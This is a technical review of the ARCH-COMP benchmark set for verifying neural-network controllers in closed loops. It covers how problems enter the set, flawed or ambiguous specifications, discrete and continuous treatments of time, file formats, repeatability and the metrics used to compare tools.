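Most of the older networks imitate a conventional controller. The cruise control, unicycle and larger TORA networks learned from model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every reading to plan the next few moves. The attitude network learned from a published nonlinear control law. The pendulum and airplane networks learned through behaviour cloning, which is also supervised learning on another controller's recorded decisions.

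If a network imitates a conventional controller, an engineer who has that controller could analyse it instead, so verifying the network is less pressing than when the controller exists only as a network. Reinforcement learning, where the network improves by trial and error in simulation, produces such network-only controllers. The docking network and the two navigation networks were trained this way and were added to the set later, in 2022 and 2024.

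The navigation problem is the only one that its proposers designed to test a training method. A robot starts near (3, 3) and must be within 0.5 of the origin in both coordinates after 6 s. It has to go around a square obstacle, from 1 to 2 in both coordinates, that blocks the straight path. The problem includes two alternative controllers, which are networks of the same size with the same specification. The first is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights for one state at a time. For the second, each training step takes a small set of states around the current one, encloses everything the network could output for that set, and adjusts the weights for the whole set at once. This favours networks whose output changes little when the state changes little, which should help a verification tool because its enclosure then spreads less each time the controller reads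 the state.

The results agree with that expectation. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 25 pieces for the robust network and 640 for the ordinary one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust network. The training method comes from the group that develops CORA, but it also helps tools that compute in quite different ways.

Still, this comparison uses only one network of each kind. Retraining from another random start could produce a network that is easier or harder to verify for reasons unrelated to the training method, and the robot with the robust network may simply pass the obstacle at a greater distance. Training ten networks of each kind would take the proposers little extra work and would show whether the effect is general.

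The double pendulum also comes with a "more robust" and a "less robust" controller, but they cannot be used for the same comparison because their control periods, horizons and safe boxes differ. The more robust controller violates its property, while the less robust one satisfies its own.

### How a problem enters the set

The Vanderbilt University group that develops NNV proposed a collection of closed-loop systems as shared problems at the 2019 workshop, where the first AINNCS competition also took place. Since then, the participants have agreed on the problems themselves, without an outside committee, in a forum on the ARCH website that anyone may join after registering.

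Tool developers have supplied much of the set. TORA and the unicycle come from a 2019 paper by Souradeep Dutta, Xin Chen and Sriram Sankaranarayanan on their verification method, and until 2023 the reports listed them as "Sherlock-Benchmark-9" and "Sherlock-Benchmark-10", after Dutta's tool Sherlock. The cruise control equations come from a paper by NNV's developers. Amir Maleki and Chelsea Sidrane wrote up the two pendulums and the airplane for the 2020 edition and co-wrote that year's report. Sidrane also develops the verification tool OVERT.

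Creating a problem requires training the networks and writing down the equations, and the people with the strongest motive to do this are tool developers who need examples for their own papers. But their examples are usually ones that their own tools can handle. Every report since at least 2022 has included a warning that the choice of problems involved compromises and may favour some tools.

The reports also give examples of these compromises. In 2019 some participants swapped the activation function of two controllers, between ReLU and tanh, because one tool could not read the original. The VerticalCAS problem is to verify safety for every choice of acceleration by the pilot, who has up to three options each second for ten seconds. Tools that cannot follow so many branches may instead consider only the middle acceleration or only the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.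 Both versions are easier than the original, and all the 2026 results are for one or the other. POLAR's developers left VerticalCAS out in 2022 because their tool could not express it.

Leaving very large networks out of the set creates a less visible bias. CROWN-Reach's strength is scaling to such networks, and this hardly shows on controllers with a few hundred neurons.

### From five problems to twelve

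The first edition had five problems and three tools. On average, a tool verified fewer than two problems, even counting the two modified controllers. By 2021 there were seven problems. The 2022 edition added three: docking, which its report lists as new, and presumably attitude control and the quadrotor, which appear next to docking in the list. No problem has been removed since.

The 2023 edition kept all ten problems and their specifications. In the 2023 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that the tools solved 60% of instances in 2021, 75% in 2022 and 78.3% in 2023. These percentages give more weight to problems with many instances. VerticalCAS, for example, accounts for 8 of the 23 instances in the present set.

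In 2024 the organisers added navigation and cart-pole and changed three specifications. The stated aim was to make existing problems more challenging, although each change made the property easier to satisfy. The old properties were false, so a tool could disprove each one by finding one trajectory that violated it, and the tool's enclosures hardly mattered.

Shrinking the single pendulum's starting set made a false property true. Enlarging the double pendulum's safe boxes did the same for its less robust controller, but for the more robust controller it only postponed the violation from the seventh control period to the eighteenth of twenty. Doubling the airplane's permitted sideways distance moved the violation from the fourth period to the seventh. That change did not fix a second flaw in the airplane problem. The airplane's three angles start anywhere between 0 and 1 rad, and 1 rad is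 also the limit of the safe set, so some starting states have no margin. A proposer who wants a true property could shrink the starting set, as the organisers did for the single pendulum.

The problems have stayed the same since 2024, but the participating tools have changed. POLAR had already left after 2022. GoTube, the statistical tool from the attractor comparison, took part only in 2024 and was the only tool to solve the full cart-pole problem, at a confidence level of 90%. immrax joined in 2025. NNV was absent in 2026, so four tools remained.

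### A stable set or a harder one

The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) justifies reusing problems on the grounds that some remain unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues add that a stable set lets the community follow progress from year to year. With the problems and hardware unchanged, a difference in the results must come from the tools. One can therefore attribute JuliaReach's more than threefold speedup on one TORA instance to its rewritten Taylor-model libraries.

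But the tools made little progress between 2024 and 2026. They verified one more instance in the 2025 edition than in 2024, evidently because of CORA's proof for the ordinary navigation network, and the 2026 verdicts are essentially the same as those of 2025. Of the 23 instances, 21 have now been settled by at least one tool. In 7 of those 21, the property is false, so a counterexample is enough to settle them. Docking and cart-pole remain open, though CORA has a proof for cart-pole from a starting set with 40% of the original width in each coordinate, or about 2.6% of the volume.

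The benchmark set still has some use, because individual tools fail on problems that others solve. For example, JuliaReach can verify the quadrotor only from a starting set with a hundredth of the full width in each uncertain coordinate, and this has not changed since 2022. Developers can learn a lot about whether a new method works by testing it on such a case.

Another weakness of a fixed set is that developers tune their tools to it. CORA's team adjusted its parameters for every benchmark in 2026, and JuliaReach uses different settings and splits for each. After three years with the same twelve problems, a good result may reflect the accumulated tuning as much as the method. In the 2024 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed comparing tools on problems that the participants had not seen, with no tuning allowed. The 2025 and 2026 editions reused the known problems instead.

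The strongest argument for renewing the benchmark set is that its networks are small. According to the yearly reports, the maximum of a thousand neurons and five hidden layers has not changed since at least 2021. The largest single network of known size is the docking controller, with 512 hidden neurons. The airplane controller has the most inputs and outputs, with 12 and 6. Tools that verify networks alone can now handle far larger ones, so the set cannot show whether their advances carry over to closed loops.

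Larger networks would not necessarily make the hardest problems, though. Most tools fail on cart-pole because its controller reads the state so often, and docking is hard even with only four state variables and a linear plant. Training larger controllers for the existing plants would also change the weights, as with the 2018 networks. One can avoid this by copying every hidden neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, which doubles the number of hidden neurons without changing the function the network computes. Running a tool on a series of such networks would measure how its computation grows with size alone, though they would not resemble a large network that needs all its neurons.

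In their 2022 report, the organisers announced plans to add plants that switch between modes. They repeated this in the 2023 and 2024 reports and also proposed neural ODEs as plants, but they had added neither by 2026. A neural ODE plant would be easy to add, since the cruise control problem with two learned plants has existed since 2022. It would also combine the field's two uses of neural networks, as controllers and as models, in one problem.

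Controllers that work from camera images are a more ambitious candidate. They are hard to verify because a specification describes positions and speeds, while the network receives pixels, and no simple formula connects the two. In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford proposed a method for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They trained a second network to produce the image from the aircraft's position, heading and a few extra variables, and joined it to the controller. The joined network has only a handful of inputs, so existing methods apply. The proof covers only the images that the second network can generate, which may not include an unusual shadow or a dirty lens. Anyone publishing such a benchmark would have to include the image generator as part of the plant.

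A recurrent controller keeps an internal memory from one reading to the next, and a tool must enclose that memory together with the plant's state. A plant with 4 variables and a controller with 25 memory neurons give a problem with 29 variables, so even a small recurrent network would test how well a tool handles high dimensions. NNV can already analyse recurrent networks on their own, without a plant. Someone proposing a benchmark could start with the navigation task, hide the robot's speed so that the controller needs a memory, and keep the rest of the specification.

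## Fixing the specification and the treatment of time

In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the single pendulum's controller satisfies its specification, while immrax found a trajectory that violates it. Akinwande and colleagues also marked the specification as false in a September 2026 study of a new tool, CLIPPER. All these results can be correct, because the name "single pendulum" covers three mathematical problems that treat time differently. A specification has to state how time is treated and exactly what kind of property the tool must prove.

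### Kinds of property

Let T be the time horizon, U the set of unsafe states and G the goal set. A trajectory x(t) begins in the starting set and follows the equations under one admissible disturbance.

| Property | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | no trajectory is in U at any time from 0 to T | attitude control |
| Reach | each trajectory is in G at some time up to T | TORA, unicycle |
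| Reach at a common time | at one time up to T, all trajectories are in G | a stricter form of reach |
| Reach at a fixed time | all trajectories are in G at time T | navigation |
| Reach and remain | all trajectories are in G from time t₁ to T | single pendulum, cart-pole |
| Reach-avoid | a safety property and a reach property together | navigation |

Requiring every trajectory to reach a goal is easily confused with requiring all trajectories to be in the goal at the same time. Suppose a point starts anywhere between 0 and 2 and moves right at speed 1, and the goal is the interval from 5 to 6. Every trajectory reaches the goal, but they are never all in it at once, because the reachable set at any given time is 2 wide and the goal is 1 wide.

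The common-time version is easier to check with an enclosure. Akinwande and colleagues define reach with a separate arrival time for each starting state, but CLIPPER tests whether the whole enclosure lies inside the goal at a single step. JuliaReach checks the unicycle's enclosure at exactly t = 10 s. Proving the common-time version also proves the ordinary reach property, but a tool that relies on it can return "unknown" when the ordinary property is true. Splitting the starting set helps because each part can be checked at its own time. In the example, all trajectories that start between 0 and 1 are in the goal at t = 5, and all that start between 1 and 2 are in it at t = 4.

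A disturbance adds another choice, because it may be constant or vary over time. The unicycle's speed equation contains an error of up to 10⁻⁴, and Sasaki and colleagues do not state whether it varies. JuliaReach treats it as constant. The choice hardly matters here, since the error alone can change the speed by at most 0.001 in 10 s.

The quadrotor's specification has a more serious gap, because it requires the aircraft to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and remain there but does not specify from what time. The condition cannot hold from the start, when the height is between −0.4 and 0.4. The CLIPPER study requires only that the height be in the band at some step, so a quadrotor that climbed through the band without stopping could pass. The study also relaxes the navigation problem's "at t = 6 s" to "at some step". The cart-pole specification avoids the quadrotor's ambiguity by giving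 the interval, from 8 s to 10 s.

### Three treatments of time

Write N for the network and δ for the control period. Under sample-and-hold, the plant moves continuously while the input stays constant between readings:

x'(t) = f(x(t), N(x(kδ))) for t from kδ to (k+1)δ.

This is the competition's standard arrangement. With continuous feedback, the network responds to the state at every instant:

x'(t) = f(x(t), N(x(t))).

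Continuous feedback suits an analogue controller, or a digital one that is very fast compared with the plant. It is the only form that immrax supports for a continuous plant, although the tool can also analyse discrete-time systems. The third treatment replaces the differential equation with forward Euler steps:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + δ f(xₖ, N(xₖ)).

For discrete-time versions of the problems, Sasaki and colleagues prescribe that the state move in a straight line throughout each period, at the rate it had when the period began. Every tool in the CLIPPER study uses this rule.

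A discrete model also has no states between steps, so a tool checks safety only once per period. In the navigation problem, the robot has to average at least 0.6 units per second, or 0.12 units per step, to get around the obstacle in time. At that speed, it could cut about 0.06 units into a corner of the obstacle between two checks.

As δ shrinks, the three treatments give the same motion. At the periods used in the benchmarks, they can give opposite verdicts.

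| Treatment | Single pendulum | TORA, two reach instances |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-and-hold | verified by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach | verified by the same three |
| Continuous feedback | false, according to immrax | verified by immrax |
| Forward Euler | false, according to the CLIPPER study | false, according to the CLIPPER study |

### The single pendulum

The pendulum must lean no more than 1 rad from upright at t = 0.5 s. Its hardest start is at 1.175 rad, still falling at 0.2 rad/s. If its angular acceleration had a constant value a, its angle after ten periods of 0.05 s would be

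1.275 + 0.125a in continuous time, and

1.275 + 0.1125a in Euler steps.

The Euler coefficient is smaller because each step updates the angle using the old velocity, so a torque affects the angle one step late. Bringing the pendulum to 1 rad therefore takes an acceleration of −2.44 rad/s² instead of −2.2. With gravity included, the required constant torque is about −0.54 instead of −0.50.

The increase from switching to Euler steps makes the task about as hard as the 2023 version with the larger starting set, which required a torque of about −0.53 and which the controller is known to fail under sample-and-hold. These torques are constant values, but the network's torque changes with the state, so they only indicate the size of the effect.

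Continuous feedback does not change the torque required, so the network must be supplying a different torque. In immrax's simulation from the same corner, the pendulum is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 s. A likely reason is that the network reduces its torque as the pendulum begins to swing back. Under sample-and-hold, the plant keeps receiving the earlier, stronger torque until the next reading, on average for an extra 0.025 s. The margin is so thin that this could reverse the verdict.

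The sample-and-hold verdict is the relevant one for an engineer who plans to run this network on a digital controller every 0.05 s. The other two verdicts are correct, but for different systems.

In the 2025 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues name attitude control as a second problem on which continuous feedback reverses the verdict. The evidence for this is weaker, because the 2026 results table lists immrax's verdict as "falsified" but the accompanying text says that immrax verified the problem. The specification may have contributed to the confusion, since it states that the system should not reach the unsafe box and then adds that the aim is to show that this "does not hold".

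### Why the TORA verdict changes

Akinwande and colleagues sampled trajectories to look for false specifications. They caution that a sampled trajectory that misses the goal only suggests that a reach property fails. For TORA, a short calculation determines whether the property fails.

Without the weight on its arm, the cart moves as an undamped oscillator, so its position and velocity (x₁, x₂) circle the origin at a constant distance. An Euler step of length d moves along the tangent to this circle. By Pythagoras, this multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + d²). The two reach instances use ten steps of 0.5 s, so the factor is 1.118 per step and 3.05 over the whole run.

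The cart starts between 0.86 and 0.90 from the origin, and no point of the goal is more than 0.922 from the origin. In continuous time, the cart's distance from the origin hardly changes. Even without the weight, a trajectory from the centre of the starting set would be at (0.206, −0.854) after 5 s, just outside the goal's edge at x₁ = 0.2, so the controller needs to make only a small correction.

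With Euler steps, the weight can change the velocity by at most 0.05 per step, so a distance r from the origin becomes at least 1.118r − 0.05 after one step. From the second step onwards, the cart is at least 0.97 from the origin, which is farther than any point of the goal. At the start and after the first step, x₁ is below −0.7, well to the left of the goal. The Euler version is therefore false for every controller, so its verdict gives no information about the two networks.

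The third TORA instance, which requires the state to stay within ±2 in every coordinate for 20 s, should fail even sooner. The CLIPPER study's appendix gives it 20 steps of 1 s, each of which multiplies the distance by √2. From the centre of the starting set, x₁ goes from 0.65 to 0, −1.33 and then −2.65, so it breaks the limit at the third step, and the controller cannot affect x₁ before the fourth. Yet the study reports that five tools certified this instance.

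An earlier paper, *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025), suggests an explanation. It describes the same instance with 20 steps of 0.1 s, which shortens the horizon to 2 s, and the distance grows by only about 10%. Its computation times for two tools, 561.6 s and 983.8 s, reappear in the CLIPPER study as 562 s and 984 s. So at least those two results seem to be for the 2 s problem, in which the cart completes about a third of a turn instead of three.

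The pendulum also differs between the two papers. In the earlier one, its starting angle goes up to 1.2 rad, as in the 2023 competition, and the printed equation has no sine in the gravity term. According to the caption of the results table, the times are for verified instances, but according to the text they may be for verifying or falsifying. If the plant and network are otherwise the same, a property that is true for this larger starting set must also be true for the smaller one.

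A proposer who needs a discrete model can reduce the Euler error by taking several short steps per control period with the input held constant, but the error shrinks slowly as the steps get shorter. For TORA over 5 s, steps of 0.05 s still increase the distance by 13%, and steps of 0.01 s increase it by 2.5%. For a linear plant such as the docking spacecraft, an exact formula gives the state at the next reading. The VerticalCAS equations are already exact at whole seconds because the acceleration is constant between them.

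### Changes that make a problem easier or harder

Participants also simplify a problem when their tool cannot handle it as stated. The direction of the change determines whether the verdict applies to the original problem.

| Change to the problem | Does "verified" carry over to the original? | Does "falsified" carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer starting states, disturbances or pilot's choices | no | yes |
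| Safety checked only at the readings | no | yes |
| "Remain in the goal" relaxed to "reach the goal" | no | yes |
| Stricter safety limit or smaller goal | yes | no |
| Common arrival time instead of separate ones | yes | no |
| Different treatment of time | no | no |

In VerticalCAS, the simplification changes the answer. The 2026 results cover only a pilot who always picks the "middle" acceleration or always picks the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closer together. If the aircraft starts 129 ft above the intruder, descending at 22.5 ft/s, and from the first second the network advises against descending, the middle acceleration keeps the two at least about 103 ft apart. But with the gentlest permitted acceleration, 8.05 ft/s², the smallest separation at a whole second is 97.7 ft, less than the required 100 ft.

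The published verdicts match this arithmetic. At 22.5 ft/s, the tools verify the "middle" version and falsify the "worst" one. Since the pilot can choose the gentlest acceleration, the original property is false, and the "verified" result applies only to the simplified problem. The original property is also false at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s.

That leaves 19.5 ft/s, where the tools verify both versions. This does not prove the original property, because a pilot who mixes the options may reach states in which the network gives different advice. A tool could check every combination. With three options in each of ten seconds, it would have to compute at most 88,572 one-second steps, provided that each set of states leads to a single advisory. CORA took 0.118 s for the ten steps of the "worst" version, so at that rate the full check would take less than 20 minutes.

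The difficulty in the docking problem is the curved speed limit. Neither CROWN-Reach nor immrax has a result for this problem in 2026. A tool that accepts only linear conditions could prove a slightly stricter property instead. It can replace the distance √(x² + y²) with (x + y)/√2, which is never larger, and the circle of permitted velocities with a polygon inside it. A polygon with 16 sides can cut off almost 0.008 m/s, which is more than the slack of 0.007 m/s at the tightest corner of the starting set, but one with 32 sides cuts off at most 0.002 m/s. A proof of the stricter property would also prove the original, but a trajectory that violates the stricter property might still satisfy the original.

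### Specifications that turn out to be false

The airplane and the "more robust" double pendulum violate their specifications under sample-and-hold. Finding a violation is usually much less work than proving that a specification holds. JuliaReach took 0.4 s to falsify the "more robust" double pendulum and 825 s to verify the "less robust" one. Counting falsified and verified instances alike as solved overstates how much the tools can prove.

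False properties are still worth including, because if every property in a set were true, a program that always printed "verified" would get a perfect result. Real controllers also have faults, which verification tools are meant to find. The most useful false properties fail only in a small part of the starting set, where random simulation is likely to miss the violation. The airplane is a poor example because its violation is easy to find.

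False specifications therefore belong in a benchmark set as long as the proposer marks them as false and does not use them in place of true ones. The CLIPPER study makes them more useful by labeling each false instance, switching off the search for violations and measuring how long each tool takes to compute an enclosure. With the search off, the airplane's twelve variables do test how well a tool handles a large state. The competition would do better to add a true property for the same airplane and network. The double pendulum's controllers also need neutral names, since "more robust" suggests the wrong verdict.

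### What a specification must state

Several of the problems above come from omissions or errors in the benchmarks' written descriptions, and VerticalCAS has another. Its printed equations add one second per step to the time left before the aircraft pass each other, although the text says that this time decreases. For TORA's two reach controllers, Sasaki and colleagues describe a single design and multiply its output by 11. The CLIPPER study's appendix describes two designs, one of which has a sigmoid output that must be multiplied by 22 and then reduced by 11. Multiplying that output by 11 would give only positive commands, so the controller could never push the arm in the negative direction.

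A complete specification answers these questions:

1. **Starting set.** What values can each state variable take, and can the variables vary independently?
2. **Disturbances and choices.** What are their limits, can they change over time, and must the property hold for all of them?
3. **Network.** In what order and units does it receive its inputs, what are its activation functions, and how does its output become the plant's input?
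4. **Time.** Does the plant move continuously or in steps? When does the controller read the state, and does its output stay constant between readings? For a discrete model, what are the update rule and the step size?
5. **Property.** Must the trajectories avoid a set, reach one or remain in one? Over what interval, and does the condition apply between readings? If they must reach a goal, may they arrive at different times?
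6. **Boundaries.** Does a state exactly on the limit count as safe, and do several conditions apply together or separately?
7. **Expected verdict.** Is the answer known, and what calculation or violating trajectory supports it?
8. **Version.** Which earlier statement does this one replace, and what has changed?

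## Publishing the problem so that other groups can run it

Each group has to turn even a complete problem description into input for its own tool, so proposers publish files as well as a paper. Other groups need the plant's equations, the trained network, the scaling between the network's values and the plant's, the specification, some reference simulations and a script that runs everything. The network is the only part of the problem definition that has a standard file format in general use.

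### Plant equations

The first proposals provided each plant in several formats. In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) built their models in Simulink, a commercial block-diagram simulator, and then used HyST, a program that translates between formats for hybrid systems, to produce plant files for SpaceEx. In *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) supplied each closed loop for the first competition as a Simulink file, and each plant separately as a SpaceEx model and a Matlab function. They hoped the competition would help unify the formats.

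For plants, the participants instead settled on plain Matlab functions because they could easily extract the differential equations from them (Manzanas Lopez, 2022). A Simulink file is enough to simulate the loop, but a verification tool needs the equations, which the diagram spreads over many blocks. SpaceEx files are designed for plants that switch between modes, and the competition still has no such plants. The published SpaceEx files also left out the network.

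Verisig, an early tool that took part in 2019, could have made more use of a hybrid-systems format because it rewrote the network itself as a hybrid system. The rewriting works because the sigmoid function σ satisfies the differential equation σ' = σ(1 − σ), and tanh satisfies a similar one. The whole loop then becomes a single hybrid system that Flow* can analyse. But the method does not cover ReLU, which most of the competition's controllers use.

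Each plant has at most twelve state variables, so the current participants can retype the equations quickly and would gain little from a common format. But retyping can introduce errors, and the printed source may already contain some. For the cart-pole problem, Sasaki and colleagues give a formula for the pole's moment of inertia that yields 0.0101 kg m², but they list the value as 0.0105. If the proposer publishes the equations as a function and states that the file takes precedence over the paper, every group can use the same value.

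### The network and its scaling

The competition distributes networks in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which stores a network as a graph of operations with their weights. It also provides them as Matlab .mat files, which NNV reads directly, and in whatever format the proposer used. Two of the three TORA controllers, which use sigmoid and tanh functions, are still not available in ONNX.

ONNX files do not always load in every tool. In 2022 the participants found discrepancies between ONNX versions and between the frameworks that produced the files. The docking controller's file caused trouble because it uses extra layers to scale the inputs and outputs, and some frameworks did not support those layers.

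The alternative is to describe the scaling in prose, where it is easier to overlook. The plant's input is the network's output minus 10 for TORA's ReLU controller, and minus 20 for the unicycle. The 2019 competition report mentions neither offset.

In TORA, the command is the network's output minus 10, and leaving out the subtraction makes a true safety property false. Three tools have proved that every state variable stays within ±2. The arm's speed starts between 0.5 and 0.6, and the first command lasts one second and adds directly to that speed, so the command must lie between −2.6 and 1.5. The network's raw output therefore lies between 7.4 and 11.5. If someone feeds this raw output to the plant, the arm exceeds a speed of 2 within about 0.2 s. A sound tool will then find that the property is false, which is correct for the altered system but not for TORA.

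Adding a last layer that subtracts 10 would put the offset in the file. The docking experience suggests publishing both versions, with names that make the difference clear.

The proposer must also explain which quantities the network takes as input. The cart-pole network receives five numbers for four state variables, because it takes the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle. One input to the cruise control network is a "relative velocity", but Sasaki and colleagues do not define its sign. It is presumably the front car's speed minus the following car's, by analogy with the distance.

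### Reference simulations

With a short table of numbers, other groups could catch most of these mistakes. For one starting state, the table should list the network's inputs, its raw output, the plant's input after scaling, and the state at each of the next few readings. A missing offset or two swapped inputs would show up in the first row. The competition reports show simulations only as plots, which are not precise enough for this.

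The best starting state is one where the property nearly fails. For the single pendulum, this is the corner of the starting set with the largest angle and velocity. The proposer should also name the numerical solver and its error tolerance, so that others know how many digits should agree.

### VNN-LIB and closed loops

In 2022 the competition's organisers planned to write its specifications in VNN-LIB, the language that VNN-COMP uses for properties of networks alone, but in 2026 the specifications were still plain text files. Sasaki and colleagues say that a standard like VNN-LIB may help in future.

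Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, so solvers implemented incompatible variants, and that it allowed only one network with one input and one output. Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. A query now gives the language version, declares one or more networks and lists conditions on their inputs and outputs. These conditions describe a violation of the property, and the solver looks for inputs that meet all of them. The property holds if the solver proves that no such inputs exist.

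Neither version covers closed loops. The grammar of version 2.0 has no syntax for differential equations, time or a control period, and its only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication. Roy and colleagues mention two further extensions, network derivatives and a format for proof certificates.

Some discrete-time loops can still be written in version 2.0, because a query may declare several copies of the same network. A condition can then require the input of each copy after the first to equal the plant's next state, computed from the previous copy's input and output. The docking problem is a candidate because its next state has an exact linear formula, and 40 copies of the controller would cover its 40 s horizon.

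The docking speed limit contains square roots, but squaring twice removes them. The limit is v ≤ 0.2 + 2nr, where v is the speed, r the distance and n the orbital rate. With A = v² − 0.04 − 4n²r², the spacecraft breaks the limit exactly when A > 0 and A² > 0.64n²r². Both conditions need only v² and r², which are sums of squares of the state variables. But the query would check the limit only at the readings, and its forty copies of the network would have 20,480 hidden neurons in total, which may be too many for a solver. The grammar cannot express the single pendulum even in discrete time, because it has no sine function.

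### One problem as a file

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a closed-loop standard should specify the starting set, the type of property, the control period and the connection between network and plant. Based on the previous section's questions, it should also specify the treatment of time, the scaling and the version. The sketch below specifies all seven for the single pendulum, in an invented format that no tool reads yet.

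```
problem:     single pendulum
version:     2   (version 1 had theta up to 1.2)

states:      theta, omega
constants:   m = 0.5, L = 0.5, c = 0, g = 1
plant:       theta' = omega
             omega' = (g/L)*sin(theta)
                      + (T - c*omega)/(m*L^2)
disturbance: none

network:     controller.onnx
checksum:    (computed from the network file)
reads:       theta, omega
writes:      T
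scaling:     none

plant time:  continuous
controller:  sample-and-hold, period 0.05,
             first reading at t = 0

start:       theta in [1.0, 1.175]
             omega in [0.0, 0.2]
             all combinations
property:    remain
  set:       theta in [0, 1], limits included
  interval:  t in [0.5, 1.0], also between readings

reference:   corner_run.csv
expected:    verified
```

The checksum is a short code that changes if anyone alters the network file. The entries "reads" and "scaling" are assumptions based on the order of the state variables and the absence of any stated scaling. A proposer would have to confirm both.

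With such a file, immrax's version of the problem would differ in one line, "controller: continuous feedback". A tool could also reject a file that requires a feature the tool does not support. VNN-LIB 2.0 already has standard commands for reporting a solver's capabilities.

Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format came with parsers for C++, Python and Julia. VNN-LIB's Python package can also convert queries to the form used in earlier VNN-COMPs, which makes switching easier for existing tools.

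In ARCH-COMP's category for linear systems, the organisers also use a standard format to add secret problems just before the evaluation, so that nobody can tune a tool to them. The neural network category would need something similar for the comparison on unseen problems that its participants proposed in 2024.

### From the forum to the archive

The participants agree on the problems in the ARCH forum, and the organisers then put the files in a new GitHub repository each year. Until 2023, each team ran its tool on its own computer. The four machines used in 2022 ranged from a Windows desktop with 64 GB of memory to an Apple computer with 8 GB. Since 2023, all tools have run on the same server, which makes their computation times easier to compare.

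Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, describe the procedure:

1. The tool's authors upload a zip file with their code, scripts and a Dockerfile. The Dockerfile is a recipe for a container, an isolated environment with all the libraries that the tool needs.
2. The submission server schedules the job and passes it to a worker server, which runs the container.
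3. The run saves its plots and a table of verdicts and times in a results folder.
4. The authors check the results and the log on the website. If something went wrong, they can revise the submission and run it again.
5. After the authors confirm the results, the system publishes them and adds them, with the code, to a public archive sorted by year, category and tool.

The worker server has a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor and 995 GB of memory, and runs Ubuntu 22.04 and Docker 20.10.21. *ARCH-COMP'25 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Ladner, 2025) lists the same specification for the previous year. All four tools in the neural network category passed the 2026 evaluation, meaning their code ran on independent hardware. Four of the competition's seven categories had no tools in the evaluation.

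JuliaReach's *ARCH2025 AINNCS* is one such package. A user with Julia installed can run every problem with one command, which starts the script startup.jl. A second script, submit.sh, does the same through Docker. The results go into the "result" folder. The instructions list the Julia packages in the environment, including one for .mat files and one for ordinary simulation.

JuliaReach's developers estimate that a full run takes at most two hours "with a reasonable internet connection", so the script evidently downloads some of what it needs, which could cause problems later. Holzinger and Ladner note that unmaintained research code tends to stop working as the libraries it depends on change. A Dockerfile records how to build the environment, but rebuilding it years later may fail if a download has disappeared, or give a different result if the Dockerfile does not fix version numbers. Storing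 the finished container as well would avoid both problems.

### Keeping a published problem usable

Yearly repositories preserve old versions but make them easy to use by accident. The 2023 repository is under the Vanderbilt group's account, and the 2026 one is under another. Anyone who follows the link in the 2023 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues gets that year's files, although the pendulum's starting set has since changed. It would help if each old repository had a note pointing to the current one.

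Links can also break when someone renames or deletes a repository. The address that Musau and Johnson printed in 2018 misspells CTRNN as "CTRRN", so correcting the repository's name could break the link. Roy and colleagues develop their formal definition of VNN-LIB on GitHub but also deposited a frozen copy on Zenodo, a research archive that gives each deposit a permanent identifier. Benchmark proposers can do the same.

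TORA shows how much a problem can change under one name. The table compares the two published statements of its safety problem.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's input | no scaling mentioned | network output minus 10 |
| Safe set | −1 to 1 in three dimensions, for a plant with four state variables | −2 to 2 in all four |
| Disturbance | up to 0.01, but absent from the equations | none |

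Sasaki and colleagues give the current values without mentioning the earlier ones. Some of the changes correct obvious slips, but the larger safe set also makes the problem much easier. The cart's distance from the origin stays nearly constant, and at the farthest corner of the starting set it is 0.99. The old limit of 1 left a margin of about 1%, and the new limit is 2. Comparing a 2026 result with the 19.2 s that the tool Sherlock took to verify the 2019 version would therefore be misleading, even on identical hardware.

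A version number for each problem, with a one-line note for every change, would prevent such comparisons. It would also give proposers a place to correct errors in a published paper, such as the misprinted matrix in the attractor problem. Authors who use a problem could then cite "TORA, version 2" to identify exactly which system they verified.

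## Running the tools and comparing their results

Developers and users compare verification tools by how many instances they decide, how long they take and how tight their enclosures are. The three measures can rank the tools differently, and each is easy to misread on its own.

### What the three measures record

A tool decides an instance when it returns "verified" or "falsified". The number of decided instances depends on how the organisers divide the problems. Five of the eight VerticalCAS instances are false, so a tool can decide five instances, more than a fifth of the 2026 total of 23, by simulating five unsafe trajectories. The number also doesn't reflect the strength of the guarantee. In the 2024 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, GoTube decided 22 instances, which no tool has matched since, but at a confidence level of only 90%.

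Time is the number of seconds a tool takes to return its verdict. All the tools run on the same 64-core server, but JuliaReach analyses the pieces of a divided starting set one after another, while CROWN-Reach analyses them in parallel. CROWN-Reach and immrax could both use a graphics processor, but the server's published specification doesn't list one. Sasaki and colleagues say that the programming language also affects the times.

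Tightness is harder to measure because nobody knows the exact reachable set. Most studies report the width of the final enclosure in one coordinate, or its volume. Volume exaggerates differences in high dimensions. If one tool's enclosure is 10% wider than another's in each of twelve coordinates, its volume is 3.1 times as large. Volume also doesn't show in which directions an enclosure is tight. A box 0.1 high and 10 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 1, but only the flat box is tight enough to prove that the vertical coordinate varies by less than 0.2.

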